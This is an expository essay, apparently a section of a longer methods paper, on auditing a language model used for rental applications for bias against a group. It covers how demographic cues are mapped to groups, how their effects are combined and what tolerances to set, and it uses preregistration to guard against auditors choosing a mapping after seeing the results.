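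One rule assigns the application to group B if it contains a single cue to that group. The auditor could also use either of Mossé and colleagues' rules for résumés, which assign the application to the more common group or divide it between the groups in proportion. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants with this name and this kind of message belong to group B, compared with 5 per cent of those with the group A name. Under the majority rule, the effect of group is the observed −1 point. Under the proportional rule, swapping the names raises the share of group B by 65 percentage points, so a complete change of group would have an effect of −1 / 0.65, or about −1.5 points.

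Many real applicants from group B will have several of its cues. If the effects of name, dialect and postcode add up, an applicant with all three loses 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 points, three times the average that the auditor was about to report. If the effects add up, the average over all seven combinations with at least one group B cue is −4.57 and the inconsistency is 3.57, so the mapping fails again. The model may instead form a single estimate of the applicant's group, in which case further cues would add little.

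The auditor can find out which is right only by testing the combinations. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* recommends testing cues both alone and together for this reason, but notes that few studies do so and that hardly anyone has examined how models combine several signals. Until the auditor runs those tests, the −2.67 applies only to applications with one cue to group B.

### What to report

An auditor can set out all these decisions in seven entries. The right-hand column gives them for the three-cue mapping with the informality control.

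| Entry | Rental audit |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model approves applications with one cue to group B less often than matching applications from group A |
| Mapping and its source | A group B name, dialect or postcode counts as group B; names and postcodes come from population records and the dialect from native speakers; informality is not part of the group; applications with several group B cues are outside the mapping |
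| What stays fixed, and why | Income, rental history and references, because landlords may legitimately use them; formality, because people in both groups write informally |
| Effect of each cue | Name −1, dialect −3, postcode −4; outside the mapping, label +2 |
| Rule for combining effects | Simple average: −2.67 |
| Tolerance | 2 points; the largest distance from the average is 1.67 |
| Groups compared | Applicants from A and B with the same income and the same record as tenants, who ought to get the same answer |

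The auditor needs a reason to leave out the label, since including it would make the mapping fail. One possible reason is that people rarely state their race when they apply for a flat. This reason is more convincing if the auditor gave it before seeing the +2.

The tolerance also needs to be justified. With a tolerance of 5 points, name, dialect and postcode would have passed without any control for informality. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) leaves the tolerance to whoever commissions the audit, which may be the company that sells the model. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) asks auditors to fix the margin and justify it before they look at the results. Both papers address the acceptable gap between groups. An audit with a stated mapping needs that limit and another for disagreement between cues, because a model can meet either without the other. For example,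 if four cues each produced a 9-point gap against group B, they would agree with one another, but the gap could still be too large.

With real data, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a result is within tolerance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) allows three verdicts: pass if the whole confidence interval lies inside the tolerance, fail if it all lies outside, and otherwise "insufficient information". If the interval around the rental audit's inconsistency of 1.67 ran from 1.1 to 2.3, the verdict would be "insufficient information".

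The claim should also name the model and its settings. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the share of answers giving the reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6 to 93 per cent across models and settings. Young and Matthews therefore recommend testing each configuration that people will use. *Instability Floors* found that noise, the rate at which a model changed its answer to an unchanged prompt, differed by a factor of eight between kinds of action. If a rental model can also ask for a guarantor, the audit therefore needs to measure noise separately for that request.

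### When two audits seem to disagree

Suppose one auditor tests the rental model with names and reports a racial gap of 1 point, while another uses dialect and reports 9. Both can be right, because they used different cues for race. If the reports state their mappings, readers can see that the disagreement is about whether informal messages in a dialect belong in a test of race. Without the mappings, a journalist comparing the two results would conclude that one auditor had made a mistake.

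The entries also make the claim of bias specific enough to check. Another auditor can repeat the comparison in the table and see whether they get the same number. They couldn't do that with "The model is biased against group B", which could refer to any of the four cues or to an unstated mixture of them.

Publishing the effects by cue is the most useful part, because readers don't have to accept the auditor's mapping. A tenants' organisation that regards informality as part of the dialect can replace −3 with −9 and recalculate the average, which it could not do if the report gave only −2.67. The organisation may also object to the choice of groups. If low pay in group B is itself a result of discrimination, comparing applicants with equal incomes leaves out much of what concerns the organisation, and choosing different cues would not fix this.

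### Choosing the mapping after the results

Four cues can form 15 mappings. Without the informality control, six of them are within the 2-point tolerance:

| Mapping | Effect the auditor could report |
|---|---|
| Label | +2 |
| Label and name | +0.5 |
| Name | −1 |
| Name and postcode | −2.5 |
| Postcode | −4 |
| Dialect | −9 |

The company can use the first mapping to report that its model favours group B, while a critic can use the last to report a 9-point penalty. Both would be reporting the numbers correctly and following the consistency rule.

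In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe similar ways of making a system look fair, such as adding or dropping the attributes under test, or searching for a definition of fairness that gives the desired verdict. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result becomes statistically significant, but note that a company may want a result that is *not* significant. Choosing among mappings is another such method, which changes only the cues and keeps the attribute and the definition of fairness the same.

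A standard remedy for p-hacking is to require stronger evidence from each test when many are run. This guards against differences that arise by chance, so it doesn't help with the six figures above, which are all real. It could even help a company that wants to find no difference, because a stricter threshold makes differences harder to establish.

Preregistration, in which researchers file their plan with a neutral party before collecting data, suits the problem better. If auditors have to name the cues, the combining rule and the tolerance in advance, they can use only one of the 15 mappings for the main result.

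The rental audit falls short of that standard because the auditor added the informality control after seeing the −9, and the addition turned a failed mapping into a successful one. The reason for adding it was sound, but readers cannot tell that from its effect on the result. The auditor should report both versions of the mapping and then test the revised one on new applications. Vohra and Ravikiran handled a similar situation well by disclosing the five extensions they ran after their main analysis and keeping them separate from the planned comparisons.

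Preregistration gives weaker protection here than in a field experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not have secretly tested names on employers to see which worked best. Anyone with access to a language model can run the whole rental audit privately, pick a mapping and then register it. Registering the mapping before the company releases the model would prevent this, if the auditor has no early access. An easier safeguard is to publish the results for all 15 mappings alongside the registered one.

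### Existing plans for audits

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) have come closest to registering a mapping. *Qistas* sets out their plan for testing how language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. Before running any model, they published four hypotheses, the statistical tests and the rules for excluding data, and they know of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that did so. They will run every model twice and count a hypothesis as supported only if it holds both times. They will publicly list any departure from the plan, with its date, reason and effect.

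Alseelawi and Aljumaily also keep a log of rulings about what each comparison changes. Replacing Maysan with Erbil, for example, changes an applicant's province but also crosses the boundary between Arab and Kurdish Iraq. They ruled that such a pair tests a combined "ethno-regional" attribute, and that tests of region alone must use two provinces on the same side of the boundary. They made this small stated mapping, and gave a reason for it, before anyone knew the results. They do not set a rule for combining different cues to the same group or say how much those cues may disagree.

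Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and took the margins for their extensions from effects published in an earlier study, a good way to avoid choosing a tolerance to suit the data. They also planted artificial disparities of known size in the rankings to test their method. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities as small as those in dispute. Names were their only cue, so they had no mapping to test for consistency. Young and Matthews had two kinds of cue, but describe their analyses as exploratory and not preregistered.

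Tonneau and colleagues make the fullest proposal for audits with several cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They recommend reporting each cue's result and the range across cues instead of one pooled value. Before reporting results, the auditor should check how strongly each cue signals the group, which features of language come with it and what else it suggests about the person. In the rental audit, this check would have shown that the dialect messages were informal before that informality distorted any results.

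For the four original cues, Tonneau and colleagues would report a range from −9 to +2, which is more informative than the average of −3. Unlike their proposal, the seven entries allow an average when the cues agree closely enough. This is useful because a regulator comparing ten models needs some summary, and an average of −2.67 is not misleading when the range is −4 to −1. But the range should always appear next to the average.

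### Who decides, and what nobody tested

None of these proposals settles who should choose the mapping. Courts and legislatures have already made that choice for a few cues. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* suggests involving the affected communities in selecting cues and interpreting results. Local knowledge can catch mistakes that an outsider would miss. For example, one of the two reviewers of the Iraqi test items pointed out that "of no known tribal affiliation", which looks neutral, carries a stigma in Iraq. But the two reviewers, who also wrote the plan, disagreed on 6 of 25 groups of items. A panel of tenants might also disagree about whether casual spelling belongs to a dialect.

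The other limit is that a mapping covers only the cues someone thought of. The rental audit never varied the names of the applicant's referees, a mention of a church or the applicant's type of job. The auditor can still use the existing result to predict the effect of a new cue. If −2.67 describes how the model treats group B in general, that effect should be roughly −5 to −1. Suppose the auditor then changes the referees' names and approvals fall by 7 points. The four-cue average becomes −3.75, the inconsistency rises to 3.25, and the auditor has to withdraw the single figure.
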